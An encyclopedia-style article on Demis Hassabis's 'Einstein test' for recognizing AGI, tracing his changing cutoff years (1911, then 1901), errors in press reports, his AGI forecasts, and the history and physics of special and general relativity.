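# The Einstein Test: Demis Hassabis's Proposal for Recognizing Artificial General Intelligence

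## What Hassabis proposed and when

The Einstein test is a proposed way of recognizing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The tester would give a machine only the knowledge that came before a great discovery, usually one of Albert Einstein's, and see whether the machine made the discovery itself. The best-known version comes from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. He described it on 20 May 2026 in an onstage conversation with Mike Allen, co-founder of the news site Axios, at Google I/O, Google's yearly developer conference. Rob Pegoraro covered the conversation in PCMag's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). When asked how anyone would know that AGI had arrived, Hassabis suggested training a system on physics up to 1901 and seeing whether it comes up with what Einstein began publishing in 1905. "Today's systems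 clearly can't," he said, though he saw no reason why future ones would not.

In 1905 Einstein published special relativity, along with other work on light and atoms. In special relativity, measured lengths and times depend on the observer's motion, but the speed of light does not. Hassabis had been asking much the same question in public since at least January 2025. Three months before I/O, he asked it using a different year and theory, and news reports have since confused the two versions.

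Hassabis was a chess prodigy, then a video game developer, then a neuroscientist before he came to AI. His dissertation showed that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that memory depends on, lose the ability to imagine new scenes as well as to recall old ones. The professor who invited him to a Stanford event in the same week as I/O described this work there (transcript in McDowell, 2026). Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its system AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. He told the Stanford audience that physics was his favorite subject at school, and that he took up AI as a tool for working on more big questions than one person could get through in a lifetime.

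Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive when he spoke at I/O. On 5 August 2026 he gave up that title to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Fortune).

### Language models and knowledge cutoffs

The "systems" in Hassabis's remark are mostly large language models (LLMs), such as Google's Gemini and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It processes text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word.

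In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of raw text through the network, which predicts each next token. After every batch, the developer adjusts the network's numerical weights slightly so that the correct tokens would have been more likely. Nobody enters facts or grammar rules by hand. If the finished model can do some physics, that is because physics helped it predict text about physics. In post-training, the developer trains the model to answer questions and reason through problems, using worked examples and rewards for answers that people or automatic checks rate well.

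A model's parameters stay fixed after training, so it cannot keep learning from new experience as people do. In India in February 2026, Hassabis named this as one of the main gaps between current models and general intelligence, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain*. A model can still search the web or read a document during a conversation, but it does not retain the new material afterwards. Hassabis called this a "goldfish brain", according to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*.

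The frozen state is also why a model has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing should appear in its training data. For a commercial model, the cutoff depends on when the developer collected the text. In the Einstein test, the examiner sets it more than a century back, and it has to hold through post-training as well as pretraining. Human feedback makes that difficult. Hassabis said at Stanford that he thinks language models get part of their understanding of the real world from human testers, who pass on a little of their own understanding when they approve or reject an answer. Testers alive today all grew up after relativity, so their feedback could give the model knowledge from after the cutoff.

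### From a question about relativity to a dated test

The earliest of these statements is in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025), an interview published on 23 January 2025 in the newsletter Big Technology. Hassabis said that a benchmark he had always had for AGI was whether a system could invent its own scientific hypotheses, not only prove existing ones. He asked whether, with the information Einstein had, it could "come up with relativity back in the days that Einstein did". He also asked a similar question about inventing the board game Go. As in the later test, the machine gets only the information Einstein had. But Hassabis did not give a cutoff year or mention training a special model, and "relativity" could mean either the special or the general theory, which are ten years apart.

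Hassabis returned to the theme at Google I/O in May 2025, without mentioning Einstein. He told Big Technology that true invention would include "hypothesizing a new theory in physics", and that no system could yet do that. "They're coming," he added. According to Heise online, he argued in another conversation with Kantrowitz, at Davos in January 2026, that solving an equation or a conjecture is not enough. AGI would have to produce groundbreaking conjectures, like a new Einstein, or in the arts a Picasso or a Mozart. Later versions, at least those that reporters picked up, left out the artists. A physics theory has the practical advantage that it can be checked against a known answer.

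On 17 February 2026, at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru, Hassabis described the version of the test that specifies a cutoff year. The moderator, Varun Mayya, complained that the standard for AGI kept changing and asked which capability would convince Hassabis that it had arrived. Hassabis first defined AGI and listed what present systems lack. He then proposed "training an AI system with a knowledge cutoff of say 1911" to find out whether it "could come up with general relativity like Einstein did", according to IISc's transcript, *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026). General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, in which mass and energy curve space and time. The transcript gives the year of Einstein's success as 1950, an obvious slip for 1915. Hassabis called this a true test of a full AGI system and said that today's systems clearly could not pass it.

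By May Hassabis had moved the cutoff back ten years, from 1911 to 1901, and the target discovery from 1915 to 1905. Both versions leave four years between the cutoff and the discovery, but the tasks differ a good deal. A model with a 1911 cutoff could read about special relativity, six years of argument over it and Einstein's first steps towards a theory of gravity, none of which would be available to a model with a 1901 cutoff. Hassabis seems not to have explained the change, and the "say" in front of 1911 suggests that he never meant the exact year to matter much.

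PCMag's account of the May version is supported by digifella's *Demis Hassabis on AGI's Imminent Arrival and AI's Scientific Transformation* (2026), which summarizes Google's video of the session. The video has the same title that Google's *A new era of discovery* gives the session. The summary gives the same cutoff and names special relativity as an example of what the AI should find by 1905. A Google language model wrote the summary, so it is decent evidence for the cutoff year and the theory but poor evidence for Hassabis's exact words.

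Later writers mostly took up the 1901 version. In July, 虎嗅网's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, presented it as a test of whether an AI can arrive at special relativity. In October, after Hassabis gave a long interview to the Wall Street Journal, Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, presented the Einstein test alongside his new forecast as his way of assessing AGI. So did 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. It is unclear whether Hassabis raised the test again in that interview or the reporters added it as background.

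The table puts the statements next to the forecasts for AGI that he was giving at about the same time.

| Date | Occasion | Cutoff | Target | Wording | AGI forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 (published) | Interview with Kantrowitz | None; what Einstein knew | Relativity | "Could it come up with relativity" | Three to five years |
| May 2025 | Google I/O, interview in Big Technology | None | An unnamed new theory | "hypothesizing a new theory in physics" | Around 2030 |
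| January 2026 | Davos, reported by heise online | None | Groundbreaking conjectures | Paraphrase: a new Einstein | Five to ten years |
| 17 February 2026 | Indian Institute of Science, transcript by IISc | 1911 | General relativity | "a knowledge cutoff of say 1911" | "a few years away" |
| 20 May 2026 | Google I/O, reported by PCMag | 1901 | What Einstein began publishing in 1905 | "Today's systems clearly can't" | "around 2030, plus or minus a year" |
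| October 2026 | Coverage of the Wall Street Journal interview, here by 程 | 1901 | The papers of 1905 | Paraphrase only | Two to three years |

### Where the reports go wrong

The Institute's transcript shows that Hassabis made the February statement in Bengaluru. The most common mistake is to place it at the India AI Impact Summit, which ran in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) did this, as did 张 (2026) in September in *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破*, an article for China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on reporting in Nature. Asia Business Daily's quotations follow the Bengaluru conversation closely, beginning with "My definition of AGI has never changed", so the newspaper may well have run those remarks under the summit's name.

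Hassabis may also have proposed the test twice. In New Delhi he took questions about how far current systems fall short of human intelligence, and NDTV's *AI Can Win Math Gold But Miss Easy Sums* reports that he answered, "I don't think we are there yet." The Einstein test would have been relevant to those questions. It does not appear in his 19 February keynote, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026), where he mentions only that he had given a talk at the Institute before the summit.

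Asia Business Daily's version differs in one way that affects the meaning. Its quotation ends with Hassabis saying of a machine that finds general relativity, "If that is possible, that would be AGI," a sentence that does not appear in the Institute's transcript. Calling something a true test of AGI is a similar claim, but it leaves more room for other requirements.

Some reports also get the years wrong. 程 dates the 1901 version to February, but Hassabis gave the year as 1911 that month. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East correctly gives the cutoff as 1911 but places Einstein's general relativity "decades later", which overstates the four years Einstein needed.

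*DeepMind CEO*, published on 26 May by Allen's own outlet, Axios, after a further conversation with Hassabis, covers his forecast, AI agents as a "practice run" for AGI and the need for governments to prepare. It does not describe the test or mention Einstein.

### His forecasts for AGI

Hassabis presents the test as one that machines will pass, so his predictions of when AGI will arrive matter to it. Those predictions are less orderly than the steady approach 程 describes. In 程's account, Hassabis said for years that AGI was five to ten years away, then said three to five early in 2026 and two to three in October.

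In January 2025 Hassabis told Kantrowitz that AGI was "three to five years" away (2028 to 2030). That May, on stage with Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, he said it would arrive around 2030, as Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) reported. At Davos in January 2026 he gave a clearly later estimate of five to ten years (2031 to 2036). In February 2026 he gave at least two answers within days. In his New Delhi keynote he said AGI was on the horizon, "maybe within the next five years". CEOInterviews' *Demis Hassabis on AGI* quotes him from a recording of the summit as saying "maybe in the next five to eight years".

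In May he was more exact, saying "around 2030, plus or minus a year" both to Allen and at Stanford. Axios reported that he now saw 2029 as possible. When he changed roles in August, he wrote to staff that AGI was close at hand. *Hassabis rückt seine AGI-Prognose auf zwei bis drei Jahre vor* (Dobler, 2026) then reported a forecast of two to three years, taken from his Wall Street Journal interview. Counted from October 2026, that is late 2028 to late 2029, inside the range he had given in January 2025. The October forecast is therefore clearly earlier than the one he gave at Davos, but hardly earlier than the one he had given a year before that. These are also spoken answers to interviewers, and he said both "five" and "five to eight" in the same week, which suggests the figures are imprecise.

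Hassabis's most quoted line on the subject gives no date. At I/O he said that people would look back on the present as a time when humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", and Semafor used the phrase in a headline. "The singularity" is an old term from science fiction and futurism that often means the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human control or understanding. Hassabis explained at Stanford that he was using it more loosely, for the new era that would begin around the arrival of AGI. He chose "foothills" because much work remained, and he expected people to recognize the moment only about ten years later. He also told Axios that some of his terms had been deliberately "a little bit provocative", to get governments and economists to prepare. The phrase is therefore weak evidence of what he expects, and his forecast of AGI in 2030, give or take a year, is a better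 guide to his view in May.

If Hassabis still regards the Einstein test as the sign of AGI, the October forecast implies that by about the end of 2029 a machine without any knowledge from after 1901 should be able to find what Einstein discovered.

### What he left unspecified

All the public versions of the test are a sentence or two long, and none sets out a procedure for running it. The training material is also uncertain. PCMag's version specifies "physics up to 1901", digifella's refers to knowledge in general, and 程's refers to all of human scientific knowledge. The difference matters because a language model needs a great deal of text to learn to write and reason, and nineteenth-century physics would supply only a small part of it.

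Hassabis also did not say what the examiner may ask. 程 adds the condition that the AI must work without any outside hint, but PCMag and the Institute do not quote Hassabis as saying this. The test would be very different depending on whether the examiner left the model alone with the texts it was given, showed it a list of puzzling experiments, or asked it outright whether two observers in relative motion must agree on the time.

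Hassabis also left the role of experiments unclear. The test as he states it involves training a model and seeing what it produces, which suggests that the machine would only read and think. But earlier in the same conversation in Bengaluru, while discussing scientific taste (the sense of which questions are worth pursuing), he said that machines would need "active experimentation" to learn what frontier science is like. He did not say whether a machine taking the test could request a measurement, or whether a simulated laboratory would count.

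He also did not say how the test would be scored, including how many attempts the system gets, who reads the answers, and whether it can state the correct idea in words or must include the equations. An earlier academic proposal, also called the "Einstein test", addresses some of these questions, but Hassabis has not connected his version to it in any of these statements.

Hassabis also did not say whether a machine that passed his test but did not meet his own definition of AGI would count as AGI. In Bengaluru he had just said that a general intelligence should not win medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and then stumble over simple problems. A machine might derive general relativity, and so pass the test, but still stumble over simple problems.

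The May version does not specify how many discoveries the machine has to make. PCMag's wording covers the "insights and discoveries" that Einstein began publishing in 1905, with no end date. 程 counts special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and the equation E = mc². Huxiu's essay requires only special relativity. A machine could match one of Einstein's 1905 achievements by explaining Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny grains in a liquid, without discovering special relativity, the achievement most people have in mind.

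## The physics a machine would have to rediscover

Much of Einstein's answer was already in print at both of Hassabis's cutoffs, 1901 and 1911. The missing part of special relativity in 1901 was short and mostly conceptual, but general relativity in 1911 still needed several years of work that hardly anyone but Einstein had begun.

### Light and the ether before 1901

Between 1861 and 1873 the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out a set of equations for electricity and magnetism. They imply that electric and magnetic disturbances travel through empty space as waves, at a speed that depends only on two constants:

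c = 1/√(μ₀ε₀) ≈ 300,000 kilometers per second

Here μ₀ sets the strength of magnetic effects in a vacuum, and ε₀ sets the strength of electric effects. The resulting speed matched the measured speed of light, and Maxwell concluded that light is an electromagnetic wave.

In Newton's mechanics, though, velocities add. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train going 100 km/h passes the station at 105 km/h. If light obeys the same rule, Maxwell's equations can be exactly right only for observers in one particular state of motion. Nineteenth-century physicists took these to be observers at rest in the ether, a hypothetical medium that filled all space and carried light as air carries sound. In *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, Giacomini (2025) traces the origin of special relativity to this conflict between Newton's mechanics and Maxwell's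 equations.

The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometers per second, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so it ought to be moving through the ether. In 1887 the American scientists Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect that motion by splitting a beam of light, sending the halves along two perpendicular arms and recombining them to make a pattern of bright and dark fringes. For an arm of length L, the ether theory gives a round-trip time of (2L/c)/(1 − v²/c²) along the direction of motion and (2L/c)/√(1 − v²/c²) across it. Rotating the apparatus by 90 degrees swaps the arms, which should change the difference between the two paths by about 2Lv²/c². Michelson and Morley used mirrors to fold an 11-meter path into each arm, so they expected a change of about 2 × 11 × 10⁻⁸ meters, or 0.4 of a wavelength of visible light, but they found nothing close to that.

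Theorists had published several responses by 1901. In 1887 Woldemar Voigt published a change of coordinates, including the time coordinate, that kept the wave equation in the same form for a moving observer. His contemporaries ignored it. George FitzGerald in 1889 and the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz in 1892 independently suggested that objects shrink along their direction of motion through the ether, by just enough to hide the effect. The Earth's diameter would shrink by about six centimeters.

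In 1895 Lorentz added a quantity that he called local time:

t′ = t − vx/c²

Here x is position and v is speed through the ether. With local time in place of ordinary time, Maxwell's equations keep their form in a moving laboratory, as long as one ignores effects as small as v²/c². Lorentz treated it as an aid to calculation and still believed in a true time, that of the ether. Joseph Larmor went further between 1897 and 1900. His equations are algebraically equivalent to what physicists now call the Lorentz transformation:

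x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

Larmor thought they held only approximately, but he worked out that electrons in moving matter would take longer to complete an orbit. Lorentz had the full expression by 1899, according to the timeline in *On the origin of Special Relativity*. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked in 1898 what it means to call two distant events simultaneous. In 1900 he explained local time as the time clocks show when moving observers set them by exchanging light signals.

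A machine with a 1901 cutoff could copy the Lorentz transformation from Larmor, so the equations alone would be poor evidence that it had discovered special relativity. It would still have to realize that t′ is the time for a moving observer, and is as real as any other observer's time.

### The two postulates and what follows from them

Einstein was 26 and an examiner at the Swiss patent office in Bern when he took that step. Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, opens with a magnet and a conductor. If the magnet moves past the conductor, the usual theory said that an electric field arises and drives a current. If the conductor moves past the magnet, there is no electric field, and the theory needed a different explanation for the current. The current is the same in both cases. Einstein took this, along with the failure to detect the Earth's motion through the ether,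 as a sign that absolute rest plays no part in physics. He then adopted two postulates:

1. The laws of physics are the same for all observers in uniform motion relative to one another.
2. Light in empty space always travels at the same speed c, whatever the motion of its source.

Together they require every such observer to measure the same speed for the same light. Einstein worked out the consequences algebraically, but the light clock, a later teaching device, gives one of them in a few lines. A pulse of light bounces between two mirrors a distance L apart, and each round trip counts as a tick. For someone at rest beside the clock, a tick lasts T₀ = 2L/c. Now let the clock move sideways at speed v past another observer. That observer sees the light follow two slanted lines, because the mirrors move on while the light is crossing. If the tick now lasts T, then in half a tick the light covers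 cT/2 while the clock moves vT/2, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

(cT/2)² = L² + (vT/2)²

which rearranges to

T = T₀/√(1 − v²/c²)

The only unusual step is using the same c for both observers. In Newton's physics the slanted light would travel faster, and the two ticks would be equal. At 0.6c, √(1 − v²/c²) is 0.8 and T is 1.25 T₀, so the moving clock records four hours while five pass for the observer who sees it move. Every other clock that travels with it must slow by the same factor. Otherwise the travelers could compare two clocks and discover that they were moving, which the first postulate rules out.

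Each observer can consistently find the other's clocks slow because the two disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. Einstein showed this with a moving rod that has a clock at each end. Suppose the rod is one light-second (300,000 kilometers) long for the people traveling on it and passes a stationary observer at 0.6c. That observer measures it as 0.8 light-seconds long. A flash leaves the rear when the clock there reads 0. For the stationary observer, it takes 0.8/0.4 = 2 seconds to catch up with the front, and its reflection takes 0.8/1.6 = 0.5 seconds to meet the oncoming rear. The travelers count one second each way, so they set the front clock to read 1 second when the flash arrives. For the stationary observer, the rear clock runs slow by a factor of 1.25, so it reads 2/1.25 = 1.6 seconds at that moment. Clocks that the travelers have synchronized correctly are therefore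 0.6 seconds apart for the stationary observer. This difference is vx/c², the term that Lorentz had written into local time ten years before.

The old rule for adding velocities fails too. Einstein's replacement is (v + w)/(1 + vw/c²), so 0.6c combined with 0.6c gives about 0.88c, and any speed combined with c gives c. This removes the conflict with Maxwell's equations, which Einstein left unchanged.

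### How Einstein arrived at it

The historian of physics John Norton argues in *How Einstein Did Not Discover* (2016) that the clocks and rods were mostly a way of presenting a result Einstein had reached by other means. Einstein later recalled "seven and more years" of work, and on Norton's reconstruction he spent nearly all of it on technical problems of electrodynamics, with no thought of changing the concept of time. By the end of 1901 he had given up on an ether at rest. He then tried for years to rewrite electrodynamics so that light travels at c relative to its source, which would also explain Michelson and Morley's result, but he could not reconcile this with everything else known about electricity and light. He tried treating local time as time only in the last weeks.

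Norton also points out that setting clocks by light signals leads to relativity only for someone who already accepts both postulates. Under the ether theory, the same procedure sets moving clocks wrongly.

He is similarly doubtful about the best-known story, in which Einstein at sixteen imagined chasing a beam of light. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, Djajadikerta repeats the common view that Einstein's discomfort with the image of a frozen wave inspired special relativity. But the ether theory allowed a wave to look frozen to someone moving along with it, and Einstein did not write the story down himself until 1946. Norton thinks the story makes more sense as an objection to the idea that light's speed depends on the motion of its source. If it did, a source receding from us at c would leave frozen light in our surroundings, which nobody has observed.

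If Norton's dates are right, a 1901 cutoff puts the machine roughly in Einstein's position at the end of that year. Einstein said he knew Lorentz's 1895 work but not his later papers, so the cutoff removes little that Einstein is known to have used for special relativity. Einstein also spent years on emission theories, which wrongly make the speed of light depend on the motion of its source, and the machine could do the same. Walter Ritz published such a theory in 1908, and a machine might well settle for one.

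### The other papers of 1905

Einstein's other papers of 1905 draw on different physics. In March he proposed that light behaves in some ways like separate packets of energy. In modern notation, each packet has energy hν, where ν is the frequency and h is the constant Max Planck introduced in 1900 to explain the spectrum of glowing bodies. Norton traces the idea to the physics of heat. When a gas of n independent molecules expands from volume V₀ to V at constant temperature, its entropy (a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are available to it) rises by nk ln(V/V₀), where k is a constant. Einstein found the same formula for high-frequency radiation of energy E, with E/(hν) in place of n.

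Everything needed for that argument was available by the end of 1900, but the best evidence for packets came later. In 1902 Philipp Lenard reported that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal without giving each one more energy. Einstein's packets explain this because each packet frees one electron, which leaves with an energy of at most hν − P, where P is the energy it needs to escape. A machine whose knowledge ended in 1901 would know that ultraviolet light can drive charge out of metals, which Heinrich Hertz had noticed in 1887, but it would have much less reason to believe in packets.

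Einstein's explanation of Brownian motion required no knowledge from after 1901. He attributed the jitter of a grain in liquid to countless molecular collisions and showed that the grain's average squared displacement grows in proportion to time. A grain a thousandth of a millimeter across should wander about six times its own width in a minute. This may have been the easiest of the discoveries to make, since William Sutherland independently published the central formula in 1905 and Marian Smoluchowski published his own theory in 1906.

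E = mc² follows from special relativity by a short argument. A body at rest emits two equal pulses of light in opposite directions, with total energy E. For an observer passing at speed v, the pulses have a larger total energy, γE. The body's velocity has not changed, so the extra (γ − 1)E must come from its kinetic energy. At low speeds this is approximately ½(E/c²)v², the kinetic energy of a mass E/c², so the body must have lost that much mass. Poincaré came close to this result in 1900, when he treated radiation as a fictitious fluid whose mass is its energy divided by c².

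### Was special relativity "in the air"?

Einstein himself wrote in a letter of February 1955 that special relativity "was ripe for discovery in 1905" (quoted in Weinstein 2025, *Convergences and Divergences*). The historian Gerald Holton counted eight papers on the electrodynamics of moving bodies in the German journal Annalen der Physik between 1902 and 1905. Poincaré published a note on 5 June 1905, 25 days before Einstein submitted his paper, that corrected Lorentz's latest equations and gave them their modern form. Giacomini concludes that Einstein powerfully reformulated problems that others had already posed. Norton writes in *history of special relativity* that once Maxwell's electrodynamics was in place, "little could stop something like special relativity emerging."

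Weinstein replies that the same equations can express different ideas. Poincaré thought that clocks set by light signals gave a convenient but only apparent time, and that a true time still existed in the ether. Einstein dropped the true time and used the signals to define "simultaneous". He also derived the Lorentz transformation from his two postulates, while Lorentz and Poincaré had started from the transformation and looked for ways to make matter fit it.

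A separate dispute concerns whether Einstein had read Lorentz's 1904 paper. Giacomini shows that the library in Bern held a review journal that summarized the paper in 1905, so Einstein could have seen the summary, but this doesn't show that he did. The editors' notes to *Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies* in Einstein's collected papers cite a statement in a 1913 reprint that he did not know Lorentz's paper when he wrote his own. The dispute hardly matters for the Einstein test, since a 1901 cutoff excludes Lorentz's paper.

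Larmor, Lorentz and Poincaré reached the mathematics of special relativity without Einstein. But Lorentz and Poincaré knew the equations better than almost anyone and still kept the ether, so the equations evidently did not force physicists to abandon it. Experiment did not force them to either, since Djajadikerta notes that Lorentz's theory and Einstein's at first explained the known data about equally well. Poincaré's near miss also relied on work from 1904. The theory was ripe for discovery in 1905, but this is only moderate evidence that a reader of the 1901 literature should have found it.

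### What was in print by 1911

A machine with the later cutoff would begin with all of this settled. It could also read Hermann Minkowski, who in 1908 combined space and time into a four-dimensional spacetime. Observers in relative motion disagree about the time t and the distance x between two events, but they agree on the combination c²t² − x² (the squared distances in the other two directions of space are subtracted too).

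The mathematics of curved spaces was older still. Bernhard Riemann had founded it in the 1850s. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published a review in 1901 of what mathematicians now call tensor calculus, a way of writing equations that hold in any system of coordinates. Few physicists had read it. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. And in the last months of 1907 Einstein had hit on the idea that started him toward general relativity, as Norton recounts in *What Was Einstein's Principle of Equivalence?*

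The machine would have Einstein's next paper on gravity, *On the Influence of Gravitation on the Propagation of Light* (1911), only if "say 1911" means a cutoff late in the year. The journal received the paper on 21 June and published it on 1 September. Einstein had already concluded in 1907 that gravity bends light, so the machine would have that idea in either case. The 1911 paper added a predicted shift of 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) and a way to check it, by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse. It also relied on the formula c = c₀(1 + Φ/c²), in which light slows down where the gravitational potential Φ is lower. *Einstein on the Static Field* describes this as a consequence that Einstein had earlier mentioned only in passing, and in 1912 he built a theory on it.

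The June paper would start the machine on Einstein's path, but it predicts only half the correct shift because Einstein still assumed that space near the Sun is flat. Johann von Soldner had found nearly the same value from Newton's theory at the start of the nineteenth century by treating light as fast particles, as Jaki (1978) describes in *Johann Georg von Soldner and the Gravitational Bending of Light*. A machine that reported a shift of about 0.85 arcseconds might therefore have taken it from Einstein's paper or Soldner's work.

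### From the accelerating box to curved spacetime

Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, but after special relativity in 1905, "instantly" no longer meant the same thing to every observer. Poincaré and Minkowski thought this was easy to fix by letting gravity travel at the speed of light, which could be done in several ways. Einstein noticed that in these theories a body moving sideways falls slightly more slowly than one dropped from rest. The difference was much too small to measure, and other physicists who knew of it did not care. Norton explains in *Einstein for Everyone* that it mattered to Einstein because he thought all bodies should fall exactly alike.

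Einstein resolved the problem with a thought experiment. A physicist wakes up in a closed box, far from any planet, while something pulls the box upward with a steady acceleration g. When the physicist lets go of a ball, it keeps the velocity it had and the floor rises to meet it. To the physicist, the ball appears to fall, and any other object would fall at the same rate, whatever its weight. Einstein's principle of equivalence holds that the box contains a real gravitational field, and that no experiment of any kind inside the box could distinguish it from the field of a planet.

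Because the principle covers light as well as balls, one can use it to calculate effects on light and clocks. A light ray takes a time w/c to cross a box of width w, during which the floor rises by ½g(w/c)², so the physicist sees the ray bend downward. In a box ten meters wide, with an acceleration equal to gravity on Earth, the ray drops by about the width of an atomic nucleus. A signal from the floor takes about h/c to reach a ceiling at height h. In that time the ceiling gains a speed of gh/c, so the signal arrives with its frequency lowered by a fraction gh/c². Clocks on the floor therefore run slow as seen from the ceiling. Atoms on the Sun also act as clocks, so their light should reach us with its frequency lowered by about two parts in a million.

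Einstein connected acceleration to geometry by thinking about a rotating disk. About 31 one-foot rulers fit around the rim of a stationary disk ten feet across. If another disk of the same diameter spins so fast that its rim moves at 0.6 times the speed of light, the rulers along the rim shrink to 0.8 of their length. The rulers along the diameter don't shrink, because they move at right angles to their length. It now takes about 39 rulers to go around the rim, so the circumference is more than π times the diameter. If acceleration can mimic gravity and also make Euclid's geometry fail, then gravity may be connected to geometry.

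### The false start of 1913 and the final equations

Einstein had these pieces by the summer of 1912 but not the mathematics to join them. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, found it in Ricci and Levi-Civita's review. In the new theory the gravitational field is the metric, gμν, ten numbers at each point that convert differences in coordinates into actual distances and times. Einstein still had to find the equations by which matter determines the metric.

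Einstein and Grossmann almost found the correct equations in the winter of 1912–13. *Was Einstein a Lone Genius?* (2023) describes how Einstein's private notebook from that winter contains equations built on the Ricci tensor, a measure of curvature, that strongly resemble those he published on 4 November 1915. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, writes that Einstein missed the final theory late in 1912 "within a hair's breadth." But he and Grossmann wrongly concluded that such equations do not reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Historians still debate the causes, but Norton names two that played a part. Einstein was sure that space around the Sun is flat, which the correct equations contradict, and he found it hard to stop treating coordinates as if they had physical meaning.

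In 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann published a different set of equations, valid only in special coordinate systems. Einstein had reached them partly by requiring that energy and momentum be conserved. This was a plainer guide than his famous thought experiments, and Norton, in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, considers it underrated. Einstein defended the equations for two years, at one point arguing ingeniously that equations valid in all coordinate systems were physically unacceptable. By the autumn of 1915 he could no longer defend them, because the theory gave the wrong motion for Mercury and did not make rotation relative, as he had hoped it would.

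He went back to the ideas of 1912 and sent the Prussian Academy four papers in four weeks. Einstein (1915), in *The Field Equations of Gravitation*, dated 25 November, gives the final result. In today's notation it is

Rμν − ½R gμν = (8πG/c⁴) Tμν

The left side describes the curvature of spacetime. On the right, Tμν is the density and flow of energy and momentum in matter, and G is Newton's constant of gravity. The labels μ and ν each run over the four dimensions, which makes ten separate equations. The matter at a place determines part of the curvature there, and falling bodies follow the straightest available paths through curved spacetime. The factor 8πG/c⁴ is about 2 × 10⁻⁴³ in standard units, so it takes something as massive as a star to produce a noticeable effect.

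### Mercury's 43 arcseconds

Mercury moves in an ellipse whose closest point to the Sun slowly turns. The pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of this per century, and astronomers could not account for another 43. In his 1916 exposition, *Foundation of General Relativity*, Einstein gave the extra turn per orbit in a form that needs neither G nor the mass of the Sun:

ε = 24π³a² / (T²c²(1 − e²))

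For Mercury, half the long axis of the orbit (a) is 5.79 × 10¹⁰ meters, the period (T) is 7.60 × 10⁶ seconds, and the eccentricity (e), a measure of how far the ellipse departs from a circle, is 0.206. The formula gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Over the 415.2 orbits Mercury completes in a century, this adds up to 43.0 arcseconds.

General relativity has no adjustable number that Einstein could have tuned to get the 43 arcseconds. This matters because a machine with a 1911 cutoff would have that figure in its training data as a target. The data would not include a measurement of how much the Sun bends light, which astronomers first made in 1919. The two numbers distinguish general relativity from other answers a machine might plausibly give, including a simpler theory that the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published in 1913.

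| Theory | Bending of light at the Sun's edge (arcseconds) | Extra turn of Mercury's orbit per century (arcseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, with light as particles | 0.87 | 0 |
| Nordström, 1913 | 0 | −7 |
| Einstein and Grossmann, 1913 | 0.87 | 18 |
| Einstein, November 1915 | 1.75 | 43 |

### Which version asks for more

General relativity also has a priority dispute. The mathematician David Hilbert presented similar equations in Göttingen on 20 November 1915, five days before Einstein presented his final equations. Surviving proofs of Hilbert's article, stamped 6 December, show that he revised it after Einstein's equations were published. Weinstein (2012), in *From the Berlin "Entwurf" Field Equations to the Einstein Tensor II*, argues that Einstein's final equations grew out of his own paper of 4 November. Hilbert had started from Einstein's 1913 theory, whoever deserves credit for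 the last step. His success suggests that a great mathematician could find the equations in 1915, with that theory in print, but it is little evidence about whether one could have done so in 1911, before the theory was published.

The main reason to think the 1911 version is harder is that several people came close to special relativity from the published literature, while no one is known to have approached general relativity without Einstein's drafts. There was also less experimental evidence to work from. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, counts Mercury's orbit as the only known failure of Newton's gravity at the time, whereas attempts to detect the ether had failed repeatedly before special relativity. The machine would have to treat an effect too small to measure as a problem, find a branch of mathematics that physicists did not use, and arrive at a definite set of equations.

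However, the problem is probably easier than Einstein's eight years of work suggest. He wrote down nearly the right equations in 1912 but rejected them. Norton (2000), in *Nature is the Realisation of the Simplest Conceivable Mathematical Ideas*, reports that Einstein came to blame the three-year delay on his neglect of mathematical simplicity. A machine that was better at tensor calculus, or had no fixed belief in flat space, might avoid that delay.

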